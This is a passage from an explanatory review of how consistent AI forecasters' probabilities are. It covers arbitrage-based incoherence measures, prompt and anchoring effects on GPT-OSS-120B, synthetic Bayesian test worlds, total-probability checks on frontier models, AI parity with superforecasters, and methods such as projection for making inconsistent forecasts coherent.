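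The two rankings still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but this does not show that coherence makes forecasts accurate. Several of the models had training data from after the sample period, and a model that had memorized the outcomes would do well on both measures. Part of the agreement also follows mathematically because, as Dragonevskiy notes, moving incoherent answers to the nearest coherent set improves the Brier score whatever the outcomes. For Mistral's average profit, this improvement is at least 0.2²/14, or about 0.003, compared with a gap of 0.019 between the best and worst models.

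Individual answers can be calibrated even when they allow a large arbitrage profit. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example with an event that happens half the time. When asked whether the event will happen, the forecaster answers 100% or 0% and is always right. When asked whether it will fail to happen, the forecaster always answers 50%. Both kinds of answer match the frequencies perfectly, but every pair sums to 150% or 50%, so a trader can guarantee a profit of 0.25 per unit each time. The profit does show that someone who saw both answers could improve on at least one of them.

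### Events that link stocks or days

Andrews and Sarkar next asked about combinations, such as the returns of stock A and stock B both being in their lowest range. They put both stocks' returns in the prompt and asked the 14 questions about each stock, plus 16 about the possible pairs of ranges. Including these 16 questions raised GPT-OSS-120B's average profit by 0.0024, which is more than its average profit in the original test. Questions linking several days also raised the average profit.

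Adding events can never lower the measure, because the trader can ignore the new contracts, so some increase is expected. A reported profit therefore describes a model's answers to a particular set of questions, and a low profit for 14 events does not guarantee a low one for 44.

To separate the effect of the links between questions from the effect of the number of questions, the researchers compared sets of eight events, each containing the four ranges for one stock and four joint events. In a linked set, the joint events paired one range for stock A with every range for stock B, so their probabilities had to sum to the probability of that range for A. In a dispersed set, each joint event used a different range for A, so this constraint did not apply. The average profit was 0.0010 higher for linked sets than for dispersed sets. A similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.0021.

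In the two-stock comparison, the linked and dispersed sets used the same 16 joint events equally often, so the questions in the linked sets were no harder. The linked sets let the trader exploit errors that the dispersed sets did not reveal. This is a reason to doubt any model that passes only a few loosely related checks.

The wording around the questions also affected coherence. Showing two stocks made answers about each one less coherent, even when the joint events were left out of the calculation. Answers about the next day were more coherent when the introduction mentioned three future days than when it mentioned two, although the event was the same.

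### What a phone battery does to a forecast

The other experiments reused the 14 questions about one stock and changed only the prompt. They tested only GPT-OSS-120B, so they do not show whether other models would react the same way or whether the ranking of the 15 models would stay the same under a different prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | Effect on average profit |
|---|---|
| How many of the 60 past returns fell in each range | Lower |
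| Instructions to count the returns in each range, then apply judgment | Much higher |
| The company's name | Slightly higher |
| The company's name and a news headline about it | Much higher |
| A note from the user giving a gut feeling of "around 70%" | Much higher |
| A note from the user expressing optimism | Much higher |
| A note that the user's phone battery is at 70% | Higher |
| A note that the user had coffee that morning | Higher |

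Notes about anxiety and about having savings in the company also raised the profit. The largest increases from these notes were about tenfold.

The model did better when given the counts, but worse when told to do the counting itself. The cause could be miscounting or the instruction to apply judgment afterwards. A model that adjusts the same starting figures separately in 14 sessions cannot make the adjustments cancel out. A headline would have a similar effect, because the model has to judge its importance again in each session. If separate adjustments are the problem, GPT-OSS-120B's low profit may be largely due to the 60 returns, which let it base every answer on the same calculation. Election questions usually come without such a table, so the result may not carry over to other subjects.

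Results for questions about the distant future fit this explanation. Andrews and Sarkar used the same past returns but asked about a single trading day two, five or ten years later. The average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for next-day questions. This profit can be calculated even though none of the outcomes is known yet.

A small bias is enough to cause these tenfold increases. Suppose a note turns each of the model's answers into a weighted average, with 5% of the weight on 70% and 95% on the original answer. If the probabilities for the four ranges originally summed to 100%, they now sum to 0.95 × 100% + 4 × 0.05 × 70%, or 109%. The trader sells a quarter of a contract on each range and makes 0.0225, about 11 times the original average, although each answer has moved by only about two points. The measure is sensitive to this bias because all four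 answers move in the same direction.

Some of the notes are more relevant than others. The note about the phone battery gives a model no reason to change its probabilities. But a user who reports a gut feeling of 70% about whichever event the question names has, across sessions, given 70% to both an event and its complement. A model that gave the user's opinion a little weight would become incoherent even if its own reasoning were sound. Optimism could also be a sign that the user knows something about the company, but a model that took it as good news for the stock should raise the probability of a gain and lower the probability of a loss by the same amount.

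Other experiments have also found that irrelevant numbers influence models, an effect known as anchoring. Jhang showed models a number that the prompt attributed to an unrelated random-number generator, then asked for factual quantities. On a scale where 0 means the number had no influence and 1 means the answer moved as far as the number did, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.95. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.04, which was not significantly above zero. An influence that weak would be hard to see in a single forecast, but the calculation above suggests it could still multiply the arbitrage profit.

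Models may be more susceptible to anchoring on forecasts than on facts, especially when the forecast is as uncertain as tomorrow's share price. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models resisted an anchor when they were confident and gave way when they were unsure, whether or not they were right.

### All fourteen questions in one request

The guaranteed profit from betting against GPT-OSS-120B nearly vanished when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions together. It also fell when they asked about an event and its complement together, but it rose when they paired events that were neither complements nor contained in one another. Asking questions together apparently reduced the profit only when the answers could be checked against each other.

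Several newer models also become more consistent when related questions appear together, though the effect is not always large. Jhang compared the probability of a conjunction with the probability of its less likely part, which it should never exceed. Asking for both probabilities in one request instead of separate ones lowered the conjunction's probability relative to that of the part by an average of 2.3 to 3.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test did not establish that violations became rarer, because the average can fall even if the number of violations does not. The typed-decision model Jev, as reported above, did not benefit.

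More coherent answers can also fit the evidence less well. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height elsewhere, either one position at a time or all in one response. The joint answers formed more consistent curves but fitted the evidence less well. Each value in a joint answer depended on the values the model had already written, so an early mistake could affect later ones. Warning the models that many curves would fit the data made the separate answers more varied, as it should, but had much less effect on the joint ones.

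The same could happen with forecasts. A model that gives a poor first answer and then makes the other 13 agree with it would leave no arbitrage profit. The stock-market comparison measured only arbitrage profit, so it can't show whether asking all the questions together made the forecasts more accurate or only more consistent.

### Averaging five answers as a test of noise

Averaging several answers to each question should reduce incoherence caused by random variation, since the average of five answers with independent errors has less than half the standard deviation of a single answer. But averaging five passes helped GPT-OSS-120B only modestly, because 95% of its answers were identical across the passes. Andrews and Sarkar conclude that randomness does not appear to be the main cause of the model's incoherence.

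The evidence rules out errors that cancel across passes better than it rules out occasional mistakes. Averaging a model's answers reduces errors that point in opposite directions in different passes, but it doesn't reduce the average profit from an occasional mistake. Suppose a model's answers are coherent in four passes, but in the fifth it gives one event a probability 10 points too high and gives the complement the correct probability. The profit is 0.05 in that pass and zero in the others, or 0.01 on average. Averaging the answers first leaves an error of 2 points, and the profit is again 0.01.

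Occasional miscounts would behave exactly this way. The varying answers are 5% of the total, which is not negligible when each stock-day has 14 answers. If they were spread at random, about half of the stock-days would contain at least one. A better test would take the most common of the five answers to each question and recompute the profit. If the profit stayed the same, occasional mistakes could not be the cause.

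Other models need their own tests, because some give much more variable answers when a prompt is repeated. In Jhang's experiment with image captions, two answers to the same prompt differed by 8 to 10 points on average for the models run locally. With independent errors of that size, the answers for an event and its complement would miss 100% by about 9 points even if the model had no framing effect. The resulting profit would be about 0.045 per unit staked, more than 20 times GPT-OSS-120B's average. For such a model, averaging repeated answers could remove much of that profit. By contrast, Jev gave exactly the same answer twice in only 39.1% of cases, but the differences were small, and Li and colleagues found that averaging the two repeats reduced its average negation gap only from 6.4 to 6.3 points.

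## Disagreement and error when the correct probability is known

A consistency check detects an error when two answers contradict each other, but it misses the error when both answers agree on a wrong probability. To measure how much error the check misses, an experimenter has to know the correct probability, which is not available for real events.

### What one outcome can't show

If a forecaster gives the incumbent a 62% chance and the incumbent wins, the forecast may have been right, but so may a forecast of 55% or 90%. Scores over many events help only slowly. If *q* is the correct probability, a forecast of *p* has an expected Brier score of

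(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term comes from the event's uncertainty and is the same for every forecaster. If *q* is 0.62, a forecaster who says 55% scores only 0.0049 worse on average than one who says 62%. The difference between their scores on a single election has a standard deviation of about 0.068. The expected difference would reach two standard errors only after about 770 independent elections, all with the same 62% chance.

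Good calibration doesn't show that each probability is correct. A forecaster who says 62% before every election is perfectly calibrated if the correct probability is 40% in half of them and 84% in the rest, but each forecast is off by 22 percentage points.

The correct probability also depends on the available information. Someone who has seen a private election poll should give a different answer from someone who hasn't, and no one can list everything a model has read about a real election. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) avoids this problem by using small artificial worlds. The prompt contains all the relevant information, so the rules of probability determine the exact answer.

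### One world, two answers, two decisions

In one of these worlds, someone draws an object from a population containing four types of object, and a sensor then produces a reading. The prompt gives the number of objects of each type and the probability that each type produces that reading.

| Type | Count | Chance of the reading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 67 | 1/2 | 33.5 |
| Second | 85 | 9/10 | 76.5 |
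| Third | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Fourth | 79 | 1/2 | 39.5 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of each type is its product divided by the total, 158.5. The probability that the object is of the first or second type is therefore 110/158.5, or 0.694.

The typed-decision model Jev gave this event a probability of 0.84 when asked for it directly and 0.97 when the event was one of two options to choose between. Suppose a program uses this probability, *p*, to answer yes, answer no or defer to a person, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for deferring. Answering yes has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the program answers yes only if *p* is at least 0.90. It defers at 0.84, with a loss of 0.10, but answers yes at 0.97. Because the event's correct probability is 0.694, answering yes has a true expected loss of 1 − 0.694, or 0.306.

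The direct answer led to the right decision even though it was 15 points too high. Chen and Li picked the example from cases where the two formats led to different decisions, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

### A thousand worlds and ten relations

For this test, they sent up to 12 requests about each of 1,000 worlds to four configurations. These were Jev; Kev, an open typed-decision model with 4 billion parameters; and two versions of Qwen3.5-4B, one from before and one from after it was trained to follow instructions. For the Qwen models, they read token probabilities. The table gives the average violation of each relation in percentage points.

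| Relation | What should agree | Kev | Qwen, base | Qwen, post-trained | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(*A*) + P(not *A*), and 100% | 51 | 12 | 80 | 9 |
| Parts | P(*A*), and the total for its categories in a full list | 36 | 25 | 28 | 18 |
| Format | P(*A*) asked directly, and as one of two options | 6 | 21 | 11 | 19 |
| Conjunction | P(*A* and *B*), and the range that P(*A*) and P(*B*) allow | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
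| Conditional | P(*A* and *B*), and P(*B*) × P(*A* given *B*) | 13 | 27 | 14 | 8 |
| Option order | Answers before and after reordering the options | 11 | 32 | 35 | 5 |
| Layout | Answers to two layouts of the same data | 9 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Option names | Answers with the usual names and with uninformative ones | 8 | 5 | 21 | 6 |
| Irrelevant details | Answers with and without them | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
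| Exact repeat | Answers to the identical request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Jev's answers varied by only about 2 points between repeats, so noise can't explain its 19-point gap between formats. Kev's probabilities for an event and its complement summed to more than 100% in all 1,000 pairs, with an average sum of 151%. For the post-trained Qwen model, the average sum was 180%. Swapping the order of "no" and "yes" in the prompt, along with the labels attached to them, reduced that model's average deviation from 100% from 80 to 44 points. Part of the deviation therefore probably comes from a preference for a position or a label, though the experiment can't separate the two.

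Despite its large complement errors, Kev was the most accurate configuration at dividing 100% among all the categories. On average, 23.5 points of its probability would have had to move between categories to match the correct answer, compared with 26.8 for Jev, 32.0 for the post-trained Qwen and 37.4 for the base version. Kev and Jev each did better than the other in four of the eight kinds of world. Which of the two was more accurate overall depended on the question format, since Jev's average error on the yes-or-no event was 18.6 points and Kev's was 29.4.

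Switching between the two formats for the yes-or-no event changed the program's decision in 32.8% of worlds for Jev, 34.2% for the post-trained Qwen and 14.9% for Kev. It never changed the decision for the base Qwen, because that model never gave yes or no a high enough probability to act on in either format. Its answers in the two formats still differed by 21 percentage points on average. All of Jev's changes were between acting and deferring. With a deferral penalty of 0.40 instead, at which a probability of 60% is enough to act, 62 of Jev's 405 changes were between yes and no.

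Jev's direct answers led to an average loss of 0.097, slightly better than the 0.10 from always deferring, while its two-option answers led to 0.171. A program that knew the correct probabilities would have had an average loss of 0.081.

### Half the gap is guaranteed error

Suppose two answers, *p* and *p*′, concern the same event and differ by *g*. The distance between them can't exceed the distance from *p* to the correct value *q* plus the distance from *q* to *p*′:

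*g* = |*p* − *p*′| ≤ |*p* − *q*| + |*p*′ − *q*|.

Dividing by two shows that the average error of the two answers is at least *g*/2. It equals *g*/2 when the correct value lies between the answers. Otherwise both answers are wrong in the same direction, and the average error is *g*/2 plus the distance from the correct value to the nearer answer. In the sensor example, half the gap is 0.065 and the nearer answer is off by 0.146, so the average error is 0.211. The disagreement accounts for less than a third of that error.

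The bound can be computed without knowing *q*, so it also holds for real forecasts. For example, if a model gives the incumbent a 62% chance of winning and a 45% chance of losing, the second answer implies a 55% chance of winning, so the two answers are wrong by at least 3.5 points on average. The arbitrage profit gives a similar bound for larger sets of questions. Since the correct probabilities are coherent, at least one answer must be wrong by at least the amount of the profit.

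Because Chen and Li know *q*, they can compare the guaranteed error with the total:

| Configuration | Average error of the two formats | Guaranteed by their disagreement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev | 29.4 points | 3.1 points | 11% |
| Qwen, post-trained | 37.8 points | 5.6 points | 15% |
| Qwen, base | 25.7 points | 10.7 points | 42% |
| Jev | 18.6 points | 9.7 points | 52% |

The rest is error that both answers share. Kev had the smallest disagreement between formats, so this check alone would have ranked it first among the configurations, but it had the second-largest error. Disagreement accounted for an even smaller share of squared error (1% to 23%), which the Brier score uses.

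The check that reveals the most error differs between models. Kev's complement violation averages 51 points, so its average error across the event and its complement must be at least 25 points, while the format check guarantees only 3 points of error. For Jev, the format check guarantees 9.7 points and the complement check under 5. A tester who runs only one check may therefore pick the one on which a model looks good.

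Disagreement was also an unreliable guide to which answers to act on. Chen and Li had a program act in the half of the worlds where the answers in the two formats disagreed least, and defer in the rest. For Jev, the average loss was 0.173, which was better than choosing the worlds at random (0.223) and slightly better than choosing those with the most confident answers (0.179). For Kev, choosing by disagreement was worse than both alternatives. Every version had a higher loss than always deferring.

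In a small follow-up, letting the post-trained Qwen model reason at length before answering improved agreement between formats much more than accuracy. The gap between formats was 1.1 points on 12 worlds with reasoning, compared with 21.9 points on 14 worlds without it. Error over the full list of categories fell only from 46 to 38 points on the 12 worlds that allowed a comparison. The model also became more confident and always acted rather than deferring, which raised its average cost on those worlds from 0.10 to 0.39, though at a deferral cost of 0.40 reasoning lowered the average cost. These figures are rough because there were so few worlds. The main experiment is also limited, since all its worlds are tiny and three of the four configurations are small models from the Qwen family.

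### Seven frontier models and the law of total probability

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested larger models that reason before answering. The test uses the law of total probability, which is also the rule behind the "expected evidence" check. Under this law, an event's probability is the average of its probabilities under each possible condition, weighted by how likely each condition is. In this test, the model isn't told which condition holds and has to infer it from records.

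In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the prompt lists how each source's past reports turned out. One source, the *Gazette*, reports that the plant will stay open. The correct probability that the *Gazette* is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the *Gazette* is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance is

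0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer with the total that its other answers implied. Other items involved machine faults, batteries, and factual claims with invented names that a model could not know from memory. Some items stated every number, and others described the evidence in words such as "usually". The gap between the direct and implied answers is given in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50% and fewer points near 0% or 100%.

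| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer | Error when the gap is at most 0.1 | Error when the gap exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
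| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

The average gap varied about 4.5-fold across models. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 it was less than 2 percentage points, small enough for many uses. All seven models were almost perfectly consistent when an item stated every number and involved only a simple calculation. The largest gaps were on the invented claims with verbal evidence, where Haiku's gap averaged 0.80 and Gemini's 0.64.

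Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate inconsistency from noise. Averaging the three gaps for each case reduces the variance due to rewording to a third. Potash squared these averages, took their mean across cases, subtracted the remaining rewording variance and took the square root. This figure, the persistent gap, gives large gaps extra weight, so it can exceed the average gap.

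Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from unstable answers, which averaging would reduce, while most of Gemini's persisted. The persistent gap was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, but the estimates use only 83 cases per model and have wide margins of error. Grok's estimate of 0.21, for example, has an interval that reaches zero.

Most of the persistent inconsistency was specific to particular items. A model's direct answer was too high relative to its other answers on some items and too low on others, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the inconsistency.

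Longer reasoning was not associated with more consistent answers. The two most consistent models reasoned least. That comparison mixes models from different developers, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. Reasoning length and consistency were at most weakly related across wordings, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. These results don't conflict with the Qwen follow-up, which compared long reasoning with no reasoning.

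### How well a gap predicts an error

Within each model, cases with larger gaps tended to have larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap exceeded 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. This comparison is weak for GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus, which had only two and four cases, respectively, with gaps above 0.5.

Part of the correlation between gap and error is unavoidable, because the bound derived above also applies to log-odds. When the gap is large, the direct answer, the implied answer or both must be wrong. Another part could come from the mix of items, since items with stated numbers had small gaps and small errors, while verbal items had larger gaps and larger errors. A user who already knew which questions were hard would learn less from the gap than the correlations suggest.

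A large gap does not show which answer is less accurate. When Gemini's gap exceeded 0.5, the total implied by its other answers was closer to the correct probability than its direct answer in 64% of cases. For Haiku, this happened in 28% of cases, so its direct answer was usually better.

Even when the gaps were small, errors averaged 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, or about 5 to 10 percentage points for a probability near 50%. Some of that error reflects how a model translates "usually" into a number, but for most of the models the error is still larger than the average gap. As with Kev, these models each gave answers that agreed with one another but were wrong.

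### AI forecasters in late 2026

On real events, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in July 2026 that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The top system came from the company Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. Parity came somewhat earlier than November 2026, the date projected by a trend line in the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

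Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range expected from chance. Their lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 1.25 points in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking.

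Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the ForecastBench result for relying on human forecasts from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

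Another difficulty is that entrants see a recent prediction-platform price for each question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the scores of 527 entries with what they would have scored by submitting that price unchanged. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, came closest to beating the unchanged price.

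A system that relies on the shared market price starts from the same number for every wording of a question, so it would tend to give consistent answers. It might lose that consistency on questions that have no market.

### What the accuracy scores leave untested

No one seems to have published a consistency test of the systems at the top of these rankings. Potash tested general models that, unlike Cassi, did not use search tools or combine forecasts, and suggests adding dedicated forecasting models. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add to 100% but sometimes still fail to apply probability correctly. De Neufville works with the forecasting company Preseen and knows such agents well, but the essay contains no measurements.

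Cassi's system combines several models' forecasts, which should reduce noise. But it also writes its own sub-questions and search queries, so a question about the incumbent's defeat might lead it to different evidence than a question about the incumbent's win.

Inconsistent answers to equivalent wordings can have little effect on accuracy scores. Suppose a system's answers to two such wordings are 10 percentage points apart, with the correct probability midway between them. Each answer is off by 5 points, which adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to its expected Brier score. That is about half of the 0.0047 by which Cassi's system led the superforecasters on Dominus's figures, and chance could easily account for a lead of that size. Yet two users who asked the same question in different words would get forecasts 10 points apart.

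The scores also cover only questions that resolve soon. We can't compute a Brier score for a 2040 forecast until then, but we can check today whether it is consistent with the same system's forecasts for 2035 and 2045. There is some reason to expect inconsistency, since GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit more than tripled when the stock-market questions were moved years into the future. Passing the check would be only mildly reassuring, because consistent answers can share large errors.

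Conditional questions have a similar problem, because they resolve only if the condition comes true. If a policy has a 5% chance of adoption, a forecast of its effects has a 95% chance of never being scored. The conditional check, which was the best guide to accuracy among the 2024 models, avoids this problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, and that the institute is preparing a new benchmark.

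Decision-makers usually want to know what a policy would cause, which can differ from what tends to follow it. A party may win an election because the economy is already weak, so a weak economy after its victory doesn't show that the victory did harm. Potash's battery items tested a simple version of this distinction, and the models nearly always handled it correctly. In one exception, DeepSeek gave a 67% chance that a battery would keep its capacity if charged slowly, when the correct answer was 60.5%. The 67% was the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, many of which came from a better production line. For harder cases, Alexander describes the institute's plan to use the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to learn the real distribution of outcomes.

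Rare events are the hardest to check by either method. If an event's correct probability is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but their expected Brier score is only 0.00008 worse than a perfect forecaster's. If a model gives 0.1% in one session and 1% in another, the 0.9-point gap guarantees only that its average error is at least 0.45 points. The gap would be clear in log-odds, at about 2.3, but Potash used only items with correct answers between 10% and 90% and treated any answer below 1% as 1%. Chen and Li's worlds provide some evidence about the extremes. In 20 of its 990 valid answers over the full list of categories, Jev assigned a probability of exactly zero to something that could happen.

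## Making inconsistent forecasts consistent

Suppose a model is asked in separate sessions how likely each of an election's three candidates is to win, and it answers 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. These probabilities total 1.30 instead of 1, so anyone who wants to use them together has to change at least one. The simplest corrections use only the numbers. Other methods use the model's reasons for each forecast, read a probability from inside the model, or train the model to answer consistently.

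### The nearest coherent probabilities

Projection replaces the stated probabilities with the coherent ones closest to them, usually measuring distance by the sum of the squared changes. For three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes, this normally means changing each probability by the same amount. Lowering all three by 0.10 gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the summed squared error falls by exactly 0.03 whoever wins:

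| Winner | Summed squared error before | Summed squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.41 | 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 |
| Second candidate | 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.81 | 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.78 |
| Third candidate | 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.49 = 1.01 | 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.98 |

The more familiar correction, dividing each probability by the total, has no such guarantee. It gives about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. If the first candidate wins, the summed squared error rises from 0.41 to 0.44.

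In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved a general version of this result that covers every proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that gets a better total score in every possible outcome. If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every outcome. De Finetti had already studied the case of squared error.

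In that case, the proof is geometric. Treat each set of probabilities as a point. Any mixture of two coherent points is also coherent, so the coherent points form a region without dents. Every possible outcome is a point in this region too, with a 1 for each event that happens and a 0 for each that doesn't. Let *f* be the stated point, *g* the nearest coherent point and *y* the outcome. The angle at *g* between *f* and *y* is at least a right angle, since otherwise a small step from *g* towards *y* would lead closer to *f*. Therefore

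|*f* − *y*|² ≥ |*f* − *g*|² + |*g* − *y*|²,

and the summed squared error falls by at least the squared distance moved, which is 3 × 0.10² = 0.03 in the election example.

The improvement can be larger. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to a second event that the first implies. Projection moves both to 0.75. The summed squared error falls by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only the second happens.

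The guarantee covers the total squared error, not the error of each forecast. If the first candidate wins, the squared error of that candidate's forecast rises from 0.16 to 0.25, and the total falls only because the other two errors together fall by more. The correction may therefore leave someone who cares only about the first candidate with a worse forecast.

### How the distance changes the answer

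Squared distance matches the Brier score, but other scoring rules have their own distances. Hess and Levine compare two that use logarithms. With *q* for the stated probability and *p* for the corrected one, the first distance adds up

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

over all the events. It matches the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. The second distance swaps *p* and *q*. Hess and Levine apply both to three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes with stated probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.99. The first row adds the squared distance for comparison.

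| Distance | Stated 0.10 becomes | Stated 0.60 becomes | Stated 0.99 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0 | 0.305 | 0.695 |
| First logarithmic | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Second logarithmic | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

The first logarithmic distance divides the odds of every outcome in a partition by the same number, here about 12. This lowers a probability of 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1) only to 0.89, but it lowers 0.60 to 0.11. The squared distance gives the first outcome a probability of 0, which would incur an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score if that outcome occurred.

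Extreme answers cause most of these differences. For the election probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30, switching between the three distances changes each corrected probability by at most 2 percentage points.

Hess and Levine recommend the first logarithmic distance to forecasters who want to correct their own answers before receiving a logarithmic score. They recommend the second for combining independent sources that each estimated a probability by counting how often an event happened, because minimizing it then gives the probabilities that make the observed counts most likely. When several sources estimate the same event, minimizing the second distance averages their probabilities, while minimizing the first averages their log-odds, as ArbitrageForecaster does with paraphrases. For example, estimates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 become 0.27 with the first and 0.30 with the second.

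A language model's answers fit neither description exactly, since they are not independent and usually don't come from counting anything. The first distance gives an answer of 0.99 a lot of influence, which helps only if the model's extreme answers are reliable. Hess and Levine's only accuracy test was to guess a missing letter in five-letter words by combining predictions from the letters before and after it. The choice of distance hardly mattered, as guesses were right about 34% of the time with the first and about 33% with the second.

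The choice of questions can matter more. In the earlier example, where the model gave 62% for the incumbent's win and 45% for its complement, squared projection gives 58.5% for a win. Adding a paraphrase of the question about a win, to which the model again answers 62%, raises the result to 59.7%, although the paraphrase adds no information. Hess and Levine therefore propose methods that give the same result however a coherent source expresses its beliefs. In their example with two sources, the corrected probability of one event is 25% when the calculation uses only what the sources stated, and 46% when it also uses everything that follows from their statements.

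### Using the reasons behind each forecast

Projection uses no information about which of two conflicting forecasts is better. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection moves both to 0.45. If the correct probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, projection improves the second forecast but worsens the first, which was already correct.

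Yuan and colleagues have another model read the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts and revise them. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 first writes a group of related questions. These cover the complement, other alternatives that complete a partition where possible, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 then searches the web and forecasts each question separately, giving a probability, its reasoning and the main considerations on both sides. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model reads all the questions in the group with their forecasts and reasoning, and revises each probability. The revised probability is the Qwen model's token probability for "yes".

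They trained the Qwen model on ForecastBench questions with a loss that gave about equal weight to three terms: the Brier score on the original questions, violations of the rules linking the questions in each group, and the squared distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts. They tested it on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, after the Qwen model's release.

The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138. The probabilities of an event and its complement should sum to 1, and the average squared gap between their sum and 1 fell from 0.047 to 0.005. This means the typical gap fell from about 22 percentage points to about 7. The table compares the full method with simpler ones and with versions that lack one component. Each figure is the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

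| Method | Brier score | Violations for complements and partitions | Violations for chains of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the consistency term in training | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| With ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
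| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy every rule, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the improvement in accuracy, but removing either the consistency term or the related questions made no significant difference. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from giving a trained model several pieces of reasoning, whether they concern one event or several. The consistency term made the forecasts more consistent without measurably reducing their accuracy, which is useful but is a weaker result than showing that consistency improves accuracy.

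The full method's accuracy was also not significantly better than that of the ten-forecast average (*p* = 0.21), though it was much more consistent. The two take similar amounts of compute, since the full method needs a forecast for every question in a group, and groups averaged about seven questions. Once those forecasts exist, projection takes far less compute and removes every violation. Projection's small gain in accuracy doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the theorem covers all the questions in a group, while the Brier scores in the table cover only the original ones.

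GPT-5.1 was less accurate on the complements than on the original questions, with a Brier score of 0.176 against 0.152. The two scores would have been identical if the probabilities in each pair had summed to 1. The full method lowered the score on the complements by 20%, to 0.141, which nearly closed the gap. This fits the earlier suggestion that ArbitrageForecaster lost accuracy because its model was worse at forecasting negated questions.

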